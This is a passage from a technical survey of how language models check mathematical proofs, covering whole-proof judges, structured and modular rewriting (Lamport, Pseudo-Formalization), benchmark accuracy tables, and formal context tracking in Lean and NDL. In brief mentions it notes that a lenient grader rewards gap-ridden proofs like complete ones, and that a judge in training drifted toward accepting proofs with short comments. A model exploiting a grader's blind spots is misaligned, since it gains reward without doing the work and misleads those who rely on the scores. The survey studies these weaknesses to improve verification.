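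Finally, a sound proof can establish a different statement from the one posed. Guo and colleagues give the example of a writer who has to show that a series converges but shows only that its terms tend to 0. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … tend to 0, but the sum grows without limit. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes faulty solutions to a problem that asks for all polynomials that turn repunits (1, 11, 111 and so on) into repunits. These solutions present a family of polynomials that work and assert without proof that there are no others.

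Treating only a special case is sometimes valid, which makes this kind of error harder to check. One problem in the same paper is about the pieces that a convex polygon's diagonals divide it into. The faulty proof deals only with quadrilaterals. The reference solution also reduces the problem to quadrilaterals, but it first explains in a few lines why that is enough. A checker therefore has to look for such an explanation, which could be anywhere in the text, before it rejects the proof.

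### The completeness blind spot

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, surveys 17 papers on checking and classifies the methods by what their verdicts rest on and what a pass guarantees. None of the papers, according to Yin, examines whether a checking method can itself be complete. (Yin assessed 11 of the 17 from their abstracts alone.)

The central distinction is between correctness and completeness. A set of proposed answers is correct if every answer in it has the property the problem asks about, and complete if it includes everything that has that property. A checker that substitutes each proposed answer into the problem tests only correctness, and Yin calls its inability to notice a missing answer the completeness blind spot. A proof that omits a case has the same kind of gap, because it doesn't treat every case that can occur.

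In one of Yin's experiments, a system answered a = 2 to a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. Substitution confirmed that 2 works, so the answer passed. The error appeared only when a program computed the full set of solutions and compared it with the answer. Testing at sample points can also miss such errors. On 20 problems, it wrongly passed three answers, each time because the missed value or gap was not in the sample.

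Formal proof leaves this blind spot too. Yin discusses Safe, a system that translates reasoning steps into the language of the proof assistant Lean. Lean checks the proof of each statement, but a language model writes the statements and decides how to split the problem into cases, and nothing checks that split.

These examples show that the gap exists as a matter of logic, but they show little about how often it causes errors. Yin's own experiments all used one family of models. On the 20 problems, the full system with its checkers solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 every time. Yin presents the benefit of catching missed solutions as a hypothesis.

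The analysis also only partly supports full-context checking. A checker that read the whole solution and then substituted a = 2 would still have passed it. Asking instead whether the list of solutions was complete exposed the missing answer, and this required very little text.

### Training a judge of whole proofs

A whole-proof judge reads the problem and a complete proof, writes an analysis and gives a verdict. To train one, Yang, Wang and colleagues assembled 20,904 examples, each a problem with a proof labelled correct or incorrect. The problems came mostly from mathematics competitions. Reference solutions supplied many of the correct proofs. Realistic incorrect proofs are rare, so the researchers had four language models write their own proofs, rephrase reference proofs, or fill in masked key steps.

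Three language models gave a total of five verdicts on each generated proof, and the researchers kept the proof only if all five agreed. They divided the data into 30 batches by source, model and method, had people check a sample from each, and discarded the 12 batches in which people disagreed with the models too often. In the remaining batches, the labels matched human judgement 94.3 percent of the time. Seven of the discarded batches came from the fill-in method, which produces errors that are hard to notice, so the training set probably has too few of the proofs that are hardest for existing judges to assess.

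The researchers then trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on whether its final verdict matched the label. At first the judge tended to accept proofs and write only a short comment, and a standard way of weighting the training signal strengthened that tendency. Another made its analyses increasingly long and repetitive. The researchers combined the two weightings and used a separate model to cancel the reward for incoherent analyses that happened to end in the right verdict.

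The judge's test set contained 238 proofs labelled by people, 141 valid and 97 invalid. Training raised the accuracy of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, from 72.5 to 82.4 percent. GPT-5-mini scored 74.6 percent. On the Open Proof Corpus, a separate collection labelled by people, the trained model scored 81.3 percent and OpenAI's o3 scored 83.1 percent. On ProofBench, another outside test, the trained model scored only 69.4 percent.

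The results by type of error are less encouraging. More than half of the invalid proofs were labeled as having an incomplete logic flow, the type closest to the errors discussed here. The smallest judge, with 8 billion parameters, rejected 56.8 percent of these after training, up from 42.7 percent. Across all types it rejected about 57 percent of invalid proofs, which implies that it accepted about 90 percent of valid ones. It therefore missed more than two in five invalid proofs even though it had read each one in full. The paper does not give this breakdown for the 32-billion-parameter model.

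### How well newer judges do

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) set a harder test, using 888 proofs that language models had written for undergraduate and doctoral problems. Experts labelled each proof in full and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. They did not stop at the first error, because an early slip in notation is often harmless while a later flaw ruins the argument. The next table gives the share of valid proofs that each model accepted and the share of invalid proofs that it rejected. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also agreed with the experts' analysis.

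| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

These rates would probably be better on ordinary proofs, since Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed. Still, the models differ widely in strictness. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as an error.

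Kong and colleagues also sorted the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted. About 66 percent contained reasoning errors, and about 22 percent contained structural errors, such as an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step. The researchers take this as a sign that models struggle with failures that require "global scrutiny". That fits the structural errors, but the reasoning errors include miscalculations and false claims, which a checker could find in a single line, as well as circular arguments, which may well require reading the whole proof.

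They then trained their own judge on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, and rewarded it for its explanation as well as its verdict. The judge reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable. On 94 proofs kept out of training, it accepted 79.4 percent of the valid ones and rejected 85.0 percent of the invalid ones. The harmonic mean of these rates is 82.1 percent, compared with 70.6 percent for GPT-5.5.

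The eight readings helped less than one might expect. Before this rule, the judge accepted 23.0 percent of invalid proofs. If each reading had an independent 23 percent chance of missing the error, all eight would miss it in fewer than one in 100,000 invalid proofs. With the rule, the judge still accepted 15 percent. It evidently misses the errors in the same proofs repeatedly, so rereading them in the same way helps little.

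Grading by points is difficult too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing each error to lower the score by a particular number of points. They tested 20 models on the resulting 48 proofs. The two human graders' marks correlated at 0.89 with each other, and no model's marks correlated as strongly with the human marks.

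Developers already use such judges to train models that write proofs. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes choosing GPT-OSS-20B as the grader because it did about as well as the alternatives and was much cheaper and faster. If the grader overlooks a gap in a proof, the model earns the same reward as it would for a complete proof. In Kong and colleagues' test, the larger gpt-oss-120b accepted 61 percent of the invalid proofs. However, the grader in *QED-Nano* has a marking scheme, which should make omissions easier to find.

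A checker that reads the whole proof can still judge each step. The checker in *LeanPRM* reads the theorem and all the numbered steps, then labels every step and gives a separate verdict on the proof. A checker using this format could mark all three steps of the n³ proof correct and the proof as a whole incorrect.

### Easy steps that fail together

Tests of problem solving, rather than checking, provide some evidence about the gap between handling single steps and handling a whole argument. The benchmark *LongCoT* (2026) contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem is short to state, but solving it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning through a network of interdependent steps. Current models can do each step on its own, but at the benchmark's release the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 9.8 percent of the problems, and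 Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1 percent.

*LongCoT* tests solvers, not checkers. A model that loses track while producing a solution might still recognise a faulty one, since checking requires no planning. Low scores can also come from ordinary errors in single steps. If a solver gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it gets all of them right only about 13 percent of the time. A step-by-step checker could find a faulty step in each failed solution without a view of the whole argument.

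Later results on an easier set of 500 problems suggest that the way models organise the work affects their scores. In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab gave GPT-5.2 a programming environment in which it could call copies of itself on parts of a problem. Its score rose from 38.7 to 50.6 percent, and to 65.6 percent with written advice on how to divide the problems. Similar advice without the environment generally lowered its score. Part of the gain comes from programs that solve chess and logic problems by search, but the rest suggests that dividing a long task can work better than holding all of it in one train of thought. If the same is true of checking, several smaller checks may work better than a single reading of the whole argument.

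Newer models have the same difficulty at greater depth. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) also tests solving rather than checking, using yes-or-no questions that require chains of deductions. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to a depth of 16 and declined at depths of 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was close to guessing at 22.

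### Turning global errors into separate checks

Defenders of smaller checks can reply that a checker can find a missing case, circular reasoning or a mismatched conclusion without the whole text, if it looks for each of them directly.

Proof by cases requires a premise that at least one of the cases holds, so a checker can test coverage by checking that premise. In the n³ proof, the premise would be "every whole number has the form 4k, 4k + 1 or 4k + 2". Once someone writes it down as a step, the error is in that step, and a checker can reject it without reading any of the calculations. Extracting the cases is the difficult part. If a model lists them wrongly, or adds the missing one without saying so, the proof will pass. Yin makes a similar point about systems in which a language model decides what the checker should test.

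A program can detect circular lemmas by following the citations from lemma to lemma and reporting any loop, such as the one between Lemma 2 and Lemma 9. Dependency graphs in modular methods rule out circles in this way. The program would miss a proof that assumes its own conclusion in different words, which Guo and colleagues also count as circular. To catch that, the checker has to compare each unproved assumption with the goal, which takes judgement but does not require the rest of the proof.

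Checking that the proof matches the problem also means comparing two short statements, provided the checker uses what the proof has established rather than what its conclusion states. The faulty repunit solutions end with exactly the claim the problem asks for. An ordinary check of steps would help here, because the solutions assert that "there are no others" without justifying it.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) divided the judgement in a similar way. It used gpt-oss-120b to check first whether a solution's final answer matched the known one, and then whether each step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. On 200 solutions, the combined result agreed with GPT-5.4's judgement of the full proof 93.5 percent of the time, after people had resolved the disagreements. In Kong and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-120b had accepted most of the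 invalid proofs. Those proofs were harder and came without a known answer, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that narrower questions can make a weak judge useful.

Whole-proof judges also use parts of this approach. The prompt that Yang, Wang and colleagues used to label their data includes a separate heading for structural completeness and a warning that testing special cases is not a proof. The practical disagreement is therefore partly about whether a judge can answer all the questions reliably in one reading, or whether each question needs a separate reading of only the relevant text.

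A shift in a word's meaning is harder to isolate. If the writer has defined a term, a checker can substitute the definition wherever the term appears. In the divisor example, this would make step 50 plainly false. But many terms in written arguments are never defined. An argument about a drug might use "safe" early on to mean that a trial found no serious side effects, and later to mean that the drug is harmless at any dose. Both sentences may be correct where they appear, and the checker does not know beforehand which word will change meaning. If a word appears 30 times, there are 435 pairs of uses to compare, and the meaning of each use depends on the text around it.

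Reading the whole argument still seems to be the most direct way to catch a term that changes its meaning, but there is little evidence about how well it works. Guo and colleagues, Kong and colleagues, and Yang, Wang and colleagues do not classify this error separately, so their results do not show how often judges notice it.

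## The view that proofs should be rewritten into self-contained modules

Some researchers favor rewriting a proof before anyone checks it. A person or a model turns it into short modules, each containing every definition and assumption it needs, including those stated far away in the original. A checker can then judge one module without reading the rest of the proof. Premise-only and full-context checking instead use the original prose, which seldom marks where an assumption ends or which sense of a word applies.

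### Lamport's structured proofs

In *How to Write a Proof* (1993), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a format of this kind for human readers. Steps 1, 2, 3 and so on outline the proof, steps 2.1 and 2.2 prove step 2, and the nesting continues until each remaining proof is a line or two that names the facts it uses. The last step at every level is "Q.E.D.", which stands for the statement being proved at that level. In a later comment on the paper, Lamport recalls that when he wrote proofs in ordinary prose, he could not keep track of what he had and had not proved.

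The sequel, *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (Lamport, 2011), handles temporary assumptions with a construct called ASSUME/PROVE. Such a step lists some assumptions and a goal, and the writer may use those assumptions only inside the proof of that step. "CASE F" is short for "assume F and prove the current goal". Readers can tell from the step numbers which earlier steps a step may cite. Step 3.3.4 may use steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3, but not step 2.4.1, which may rest on assumptions that held only within step 2.

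The faulty proof by cases discussed earlier, which claims that x² ≤ 9 whenever x ≤ 3, looks like this in Lamport's style:

| Step | Claim | Facts used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x ≤ 9 | x ≤ 3 |
| 2 | CASE x ≥ 0 | |
| 2.1 | x² ≤ 3x | x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 |
| 2.2 | Q.E.D. | 1, 2.1 |
| 3 | CASE x < 0 | |
| 3.1 | x² ≤ 3x | ? |
| 3.2 | Q.E.D. | 1, 3.1 |
| 4 | Q.E.D. | 2, 3, and the fact that one of the cases holds |

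At step 3.1 the writer has to name the facts that justify the step, but only x ≤ 3, x < 0 and step 1 are available, and x² ≤ 3x does not follow from them. Citing step 2.1 would break the numbering rule. The format also helps catch missing cases, because the writer must explain at step 4 why the cases cover everything.

Lamport's evidence that this catches errors comes from his own work. He expanded a half-page proof from John Kelley's topology textbook for a class, and had written five pages before he saw that it was wrong. Two decades later he reread the proof several times without seeing the error, but found it within minutes when he began rewriting the proof in structured form. He and Martín Abadi also rewrote the proofs in one of their papers and found serious mistakes in almost every one, although the theorems were true. In their next collaboration, some of their conjectures turned out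 to be false.

These are anecdotes, and nobody spent the same hours rereading the prose proofs for comparison. The person rewriting was also an expert looking for mistakes. Lamport mentions a mathematician who tried and failed to find Kelley's error by writing a structured proof, then found it while typing the proof up for Lamport to read. Lamport advises expanding a proof until the lowest steps are obvious and then going one level further, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the extra detail.

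Prose proofs seem to need this kind of rewriting. *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) is based on the best source Lamport could find, 84 reviews by the algebraist George Bergman, who read papers unusually carefully. Lamport judged that 28 of the reviews reported a serious error and that 11 of those involved a false result. The sample was not random and covered only one field.

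Structured proofs are laborious to write, and few mathematicians have adopted them. Lamport still complained in *Making Math More Rigorous* (2022) that mathematicians write proofs as they did centuries ago. A language model can now rewrite proofs into this form.

### Pseudo-Formalization

Barkallah and colleagues call their format Pseudo-Formalization. A module is a triple (P, c, π), written in ordinary language, where P is a set of premises, c is the conclusion and π is the proof of c. The premises are the definitions and assumptions in force. A module links separately to results that other modules have established.

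The links form two graphs. The first, the dependency graph G, has a link from module i to module j whenever the proof of i uses the conclusion of j. G must have no cycles, because otherwise two lemmas could rely on each other and both pass their checks without either being proved.

The scope-inheritance forest T links each module to the module whose premises it inherits, such as a section that opens with "let S be a vector space". The premises available in module i are its own and those of all its ancestors in T:

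Pᵢ ∪ ⋃ Pⱼ, taken over every ancestor j of i.

No module may have two parents in T, because their premises could conflict. For example, a module that inherited from both cases in the table above would assume both x ≥ 0 and x < 0. Each module therefore inherits its assumptions from a single line of ancestors, though it can use results from many places.

The checker receives one module at a time, with all its premises. For each module cited, it also receives the premises and conclusions, but not the proof. It takes the cited conclusions as true but must check that their premises hold in the current module. This is looser than Lamport's numbering, which forbids step 3.1 from citing step 2.1. Pseudo-Formalization allows the citation but requires a proof that x ≥ 0.

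The format also exposes some errors that lie in no single step. In the proof about cubes that omitted the numbers 4k + 3, the top module would put the claim about "every whole number" next to the conclusions for only three cases, so a reader could see the gap within a few lines. A circular proof is harder to handle because it can't be faithfully translated into a graph without cycles. The rewriter has to break the format or leave out a link, and a lemma missing its link may then fail the check for lack of support.

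### The theorem about context length

Barkallah and colleagues prove that the text needed for each check does not have to grow with the proof. They call a rewritten proof good if the forest T has depth at most D and if the premises, conclusion and proof of every module have length at most L, where D and L do not depend on the number of modules n. A transformer of fixed size (the kind of network behind language models) can then check the proof in about n calls, each with a context no longer than

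c · L(L + D + 1),

where c depends only on the checking procedure.

The bound comes from counting characters. A module has at most D ancestors, and each contributes at most L characters of premises. A proof of L characters can cite at most L other modules, since each citation takes at least one character. Reading the whole proof at once, by comparison, requires an input that grows in proportion to n.

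The theorem limits only the length of the checker's input, so it would hold even for a checker that accepted everything. Barkallah and colleagues infer that shorter inputs will lead to better verdicts from the finding that models do worse on longer inputs. The bound is also very loose. With L = 2,000 and D = 3, the formula gives about 4 million characters even before multiplying by c, because it allows for a module that cites 2,000 others. Real modules are much smaller. On competition proofs, Barkallah and colleagues found that the amount of text in each check stayed roughly constant as the proofs got longer.

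The formal definition of a module's context includes the premises that a cited module states but not the ones it inherits. Suppose a module proves x² ≤ 3x inside the case x ≥ 0 and inherits that assumption without restating it. If a module in the case x < 0 cites this result, the checker is given x² ≤ 3x with no condition on the sign of x, and may accept the same error that the format was supposed to expose. Including the inherited premises would fix this and add at most D · L² characters per check, so the context would still not grow with n. The rewriter is instructed to restate assumptions that a reader would otherwise have to trace back through several statements, which reduces the risk.

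### From prose to a verdict

The pipeline has four stages:

1. *Translation.* A model rewrites the proof into modules, with instructions to keep the original wording where possible and not to repair anything. A separate query compares the modules with the original and sends back any that differ in meaning.
2. *Block verification.* The model checks each module in its own query. If it rejects one, it also says whether the fault is a genuine gap, a harmless omission or a mistake that a small local change would fix.
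3. *Calibration.* The model receives the original proof, the rewritten version and all the objections. It decides which objections apply to the original and assigns them to the original steps.
4. *Pessimistic pooling.* The first three stages run k times, and a step counts as faulty if any run flags it. More runs can only add flags, so recall tends to rise and precision to fall.

The pooling rule comes from earlier work on checking proofs piece by piece. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a method that checks a whole proof, then its halves, then smaller parts, and stops when it finds an error. In n rounds, it makes at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks. The method divides a proof by length, whereas Pseudo-Formalization divides it by its logic.

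Rewriting helped expose the error in the faulty solution to problem 6 of the 2024 Olympiad, in which a late lemma overstates an early one. The rewritten version places the early lemma's exact statement, that S cannot contain both d and −d, beside the argument that misuses it, and the block verifier rejected the late lemma for strengthening that statement. This worked because the rewriter kept the early lemma's wording. If it had given the early lemma the stronger conclusion, the late lemma would have looked valid, and the checker would have had to notice that the early lemma's proof did not establish that conclusion.

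### Three tests

Barkallah and colleagues compared the pipeline with a single query asking the same model to read the whole proof and list its errors. They pooled each method's runs pessimistically.

The first test used Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions that frontier models wrote for 80 competition problems, with a correctness label on each of 1,860 steps. With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both methods found around 90 percent of the faulty steps, and Pseudo-Formalization raised 28 percent fewer false flags per proof. When the task was only to say whether a proof contained an error, Pseudo-Formalization caught more flawed proofs, but its precision was not consistently better.

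The second test used 100 mathematics papers from the preprint server arXiv, containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected. Pseudo-Formalization found more of these errors than the other method and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. Both methods missed roughly 40 percent of the known errors after eight runs, and both reported several unmatched errors per paper. Some of the unmatched errors may be real mistakes that the authors never disclosed, so the measured precision is a lower bound. The measured recall may be too high, because a report counted as correct if it named the right theorem or a place inside its proof, even if it described a different error.

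The third test required the correct location of each error and the correct objection to it. It used proofs from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems problems from mathematicians' own research. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the design of the round that supplied them. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), four systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 submissions, which each received at least two expert referee reports. Barkallah and colleagues dropped one error-ridden system and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 proofs, 3 of them correct, with 24 errors in the other 13.

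In a single run with GPT-5.5, Pseudo-Formalization had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for the single query. Further runs raised Pseudo-Formalization's recall to 0.71 but hardly changed the single query's.

The single-run difference is about three of the 24 errors. GPT-5.5 also matched the reported errors to the referees' findings, and Barkallah and colleagues checked eight of the matches credited to their own method and disagreed with two. If a quarter of all that method's matches were wrong, its recall would be about 0.5, although the other method's recall would probably fall too. A larger test should now be possible because First Proof released a third round in October 2026, with referee reports on the output of five systems.

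Pseudo-Formalization is also expensive. Eight runs on Hard2Verify cost $264, against $30 for the single-query method, and on the arXiv papers the costs were $772 and $76. One run of the pipeline costs about as much as eight runs of the simpler method. Barkallah and colleagues argue that more runs of the simpler method would not improve results as much. This is plausible under pessimistic pooling, since each extra run can add false flags. A majority vote over the eight runs might be a stronger competitor.

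### Checking each step alone or with the whole solution in view

Barkallah and colleagues also tested the pipeline on Hard2Verify with parts removed one at a time. Two variants skip the rewriting and grade each original step in a separate query, which allows a fairly direct comparison of local and global checking.

In one variant the model saw only the problem and the step, and in the other it also saw the whole solution. Seeing the solution improved both precision and recall at every number of runs. Part of this difference comes from the labels, because Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and a checker that sees no earlier steps cannot know that it does. The isolated checker also received no premises, unlike the premise-only checkers of Ling and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues, so the result shows that context is necessary but not how much is needed.

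Grading each step separately with the full solution in view was more conservative than grading all the steps in one query, and it needed six runs, or about 56 queries per solution, to match the single query's recall. Solutions had 9.3 steps on average and 9.9 modules after rewriting, so grading by step and grading by module took a similar number of queries per run. Splitting the grading into many queries therefore doesn't explain the success of Pseudo-Formalization.

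The rewriting itself seems to explain more of the improvement. When Barkallah and colleagues gave a model the rewritten proof in one query, with no separate module checks, it did better than a single query on the original proof. It did worse than the full pipeline, so checking the modules separately also helped. A full-context checker could use the rewriting alone and read a better-organised text.

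Without calibration, the pipeline did worse than the single query on the original proof, partly because the block verifier also rejects modules for harmless omissions and easily repaired slips, which then count as errors. Besides sorting the objections, the calibrator in this test had instructions to inspect the original steps and add errors that the module checks had missed. It was checking the proof in full context with the objections as a guide, so the Hard2Verify results do not show that checking modules can replace reading the whole proof.

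First Proof is a cleaner test in this respect because the calibrator there could not add errors, and it could reject an objection only by quoting a passage of the original proof that supplied the missing reasoning. The higher recall must therefore have come from earlier stages. One of these stages checked that the proof established the theorem that was posed, but the single-query method also included this check.

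### What translation can hide

The theorem assumes a good modular proof, which the translator must first produce. The translator, faithfulness checker and calibrator all take the entire original proof as input, and only block verification has short inputs. Pseudo-Formalization therefore moves much of the long-range reading into translation, as premise extraction moves it into finding premises.

A translator that silently repairs a faulty step is more dangerous than one that omits an assumption. If the translator drops x ≥ 0 from the module for the first case, the checker will reject a sound step, but the calibrator can find the assumption in the original and dismiss the objection. If the translator instead replaces x < 0 with x ≥ 0 in the second case, the faulty step becomes valid and the module passes. The calibrator receives no objection and will notice the error only if it rereads that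 part of the original unprompted. A model trained on many correct proofs may tend to make such repairs.

The faithfulness check is meant to catch both. It tests whether a module claims more or less than the original, drops or adds an argument, changes the notation, misstates the logic, or has the wrong assumptions in scope. It does not test whether the mathematics is right. On Hard2Verify, the translator had at most three attempts, and if the third still failed the check, the pipeline used it anyway.

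Removing the faithfulness check lowered performance slightly and cut costs by roughly a quarter. Barkallah and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether to keep the check. The small loss may mean that the translations were usually faithful, or that the check missed most of the unfaithful ones, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Solutions of nine or ten steps are also easy to translate. Unfaithful translations should be more likely in a research paper, where an assumption may lie twenty pages back, but Barkallah and colleagues report no such experiment on their research-level tests.

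For First Proof, Barkallah and colleagues added a check of the whole rewritten text for lost definitions and altered quantifiers, such as "almost every" turning into "every". *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a similar use of separate checks in a system that translates research mathematics into the formal language Lean. One model checks whether the Lean code matches the informal statement, and another checks whether the informal proof is correct. Separating these checks makes sense because a model asked to judge a proof while translating it may fix the proof's errors.

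Writing the proof in modules from the start would avoid translation. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to do this. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that already works similarly. It plans a proof as numbered sections with a dependency graph, and a reviewer checks each finished section against its assigned task and the sections it depends on. If a section fails, the system redoes only that section. The assembled proof still goes through a global check, so the system's designers evidently did not think local reviews were enough.

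### How large a module should be

Smaller modules are easier to check, but they require more cuts, and at every cut the rewriter has to decide what to carry over. *Graph of Verification*, by Fang, Zhang and colleagues, treats the size of the unit being checked and the amount of earlier material the checker sees with it as separate choices. The unit can range from a single equation to a paragraph or more, and the earlier material can range from the direct premises to everything already accepted.

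One experiment tested small units with minimal context on sums. Each example starts with a row of N four-digit numbers. Adding each adjacent pair gives a shorter row, and this repeats until one number is left. Half of the 500 examples for each N had one wrong digit. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct examples accepted and the share of flawed examples in which the model found the first error. With eight starting numbers, which require 28 additions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 98.1 when it saw one addition at a time with its two inputs and 49.5 when it read the whole calculation. With two starting numbers, and so a single addition, the scores were 98.7 and 99.6 respectively.

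When the models read everything at once, they wrote out what looked like a check of each equation and still missed errors. This is good evidence that dividing the work can help a model check carefully. But little follows from it about modular proofs, because every addition has two known inputs and no assumption stops applying.

For ordinary solutions, Fang and colleagues treated each paragraph as a unit and gave the checker all the earlier paragraphs it had accepted. The next table shows the same score on ProcessBench problems. PARC is the premise-extraction method of Mukherjee and colleagues.

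| Model and problems | Whole solution at once | PARC | Paragraphs with all earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 34.6 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH | 49.4 | 66.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH | 60.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, OlympiadBench | 35.9 | not reported | 65.2 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that in loosely written text it is safer to include too much context than to rely on extracted premises. The table is consistent with that conclusion but cannot establish it, because the methods differ in both unit size and context. Fang and colleagues also took the figures for PARC and for whole solutions from other sources rather than running those methods. Some of the gain came from stricter judging. On OlympiadBench, Llama 3.3 70B found the first error in 57.0 percent of flawed solutions, up from 30.9, but accepted only 64.6 percent of correct ones, down from 90.0.

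These results seem to conflict with the experiment in which Barkallah and colleagues graded steps one by one and recall fell, but the tasks and models differed. In ProcessBench, checking stops at the first error, so the checker never has to mark a step wrong for building on an earlier mistake, as it must in Hard2Verify. The Qwen models are also much weaker than GPT-5.4 mini and may gain more from checking one paragraph at a time.

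## The view that a program should keep track of the context

When a proof is in a formal language, a program can keep a list of the statements in force and consult it at every step. The program adds an assumption when the writer makes one and drops it when the scope ends. A step that relies on a line four thousand steps back is then no harder to check than one that relies on the line above. Barkallah and colleagues have a model do this tracking when it rewrites a proof into modules. Advocates of mechanical checking leave it to a program because it is plain bookkeeping. The difficulty for them is that most arguments are in prose, and somebody has to translate them first.

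### An assumption base, line by line

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* defines a language, NDL, that is small enough to show the whole mechanism. It covers only propositional logic, in which letters stand for whole statements. The program that checks NDL proofs is a function I(D, β), where D is the proof and β (beta) is the assumption base, the finite set of formulas that the proof may take for granted. The function returns either one conclusion or an error. It treats the parts of a proof as follows:

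- *Inference rules.* Most of the 24 built-in rules work only if every formula they use is in β.
- *assume p D′.* The program evaluates the body D′ in β ∪ {p}. If the body yields q, the result is p ⇒ q.
- *{D₁; D₂}.* The program evaluates D₁ in β, then D₂ in β together with the conclusion of D₁.

The faulty proof by cases from earlier sections, which claims that x² ≤ 9 whenever x ≤ 3, makes a good test. Let P stand for x ≥ 0, Q for x² ≤ 3x and R for x² ≤ 9. If x ≤ 3, then P ⇒ Q and Q ⇒ R are both true, so the proof can start from them. The rule "mp" (modus ponens) derives q from p ⇒ q and p.

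| Line | NDL text | Assumption base afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | assert premise-1 := (P ⇒ Q) | P ⇒ Q |
| 2 | assert premise-2 := (Q ⇒ R) | P ⇒ Q, Q ⇒ R |
| 3 | assume P { | P ⇒ Q, Q ⇒ R, P |
| 4 | Q BY mp on premise-1, P; | P ⇒ Q, Q ⇒ R, P, Q |
| 5 | R BY mp on premise-2, Q | unchanged; R is the result of the block |
| 6 | }; | P ⇒ Q, Q ⇒ R, P ⇒ R |
| 7 | assume ¬P { | P ⇒ Q, Q ⇒ R, P ⇒ R, ¬P |
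| 8 | R BY mp on premise-2, Q | error: Q is not in the base |

At line 6 the base loses both P and Q and gains P ⇒ R, which holds whatever the sign of x. Line 8 repeats line 5 word for word, but Q was available only inside the first case. The writer can't derive Q again there, because premise-1 requires P.

NDL is sound, meaning that if I(D, β) = p, then p follows logically from β. Every logical consequence of β also has an NDL proof. But the program has no information about numbers, so it accepts the premise P ⇒ Q without checking whether it is true. If the writer had also asserted ¬P ⇒ Q as a premise, the program would have accepted the faulty proof. Using a program to keep track of the context is still worthwhile, because models that write NDL proofs often make inferences that they reject when given the same inference on its own.

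### The local context in Lean

Lean keeps a richer record. Each goal in a Lean proof has a local context, which lists the named variables and hypotheses that can be used to prove it. Splitting a proof into the cases x ≥ 0 and x < 0 creates two goals, each with its own context. Suppose the writer names the hypothesis x ≤ 3 "hx" and the case hypothesis "h". A line that proves x² ≤ 3x from hx and h works in the first case, where h is x ≥ 0. If the writer copies that line into the second case, Lean reports an error because h is now x < 0.

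Because the context includes variables, Lean can also catch errors in the order of choices, which NDL cannot express. In the earlier proof that 1/n tends to 0, the context would list ε, then N, then the hypothesis N > 1/ε. To prove the faulty claim that 1/N is smaller than every positive number, the writer has to introduce a new positive number δ, and nothing in the context relates N to δ.

Lean's interactive commands build a complete proof object, which a small program called the kernel then checks. In that object, a proof of "if p then q" is a function that takes a proof of p and returns a proof of q. The assumption p is the function's input, so using it after its scope has ended is like using the input outside the function.

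Formal proofs refer to earlier results by name instead of pointing vaguely to earlier text. In one proof in *LeanPRM*, the prose justifies a step by citing a sum of three nonnegative terms "(as shown above)". The Lean line beside it names the three results it needs, hsq1, hsq2 and hsq3, and Lean looks them up.

### Two certificate formats for SAT solvers

SAT solvers offer a cleaner comparison between giving a checker everything and giving it a list of premises. A SAT solver receives a list of clauses, each a set of literals (variables or their negations) joined by "or", and looks for a way to make every clause true. If there is none, it can write a certificate, a sequence of further clauses that ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. A checker goes through the certificate and decides whether the current clauses justify each addition.

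Take the clauses (1) a ∨ b, (2) ¬a ∨ b, (3) a ∨ ¬b and (4) ¬a ∨ ¬b. No values of a and b satisfy all four. Here is a certificate in simplified versions of two formats, DRAT and LRAT:

| Step | New clause | DRAT gives | LRAT gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | b | b | b, from 1 and 2 |
| 6 | empty | empty | empty, from 5, 3 and 4 |

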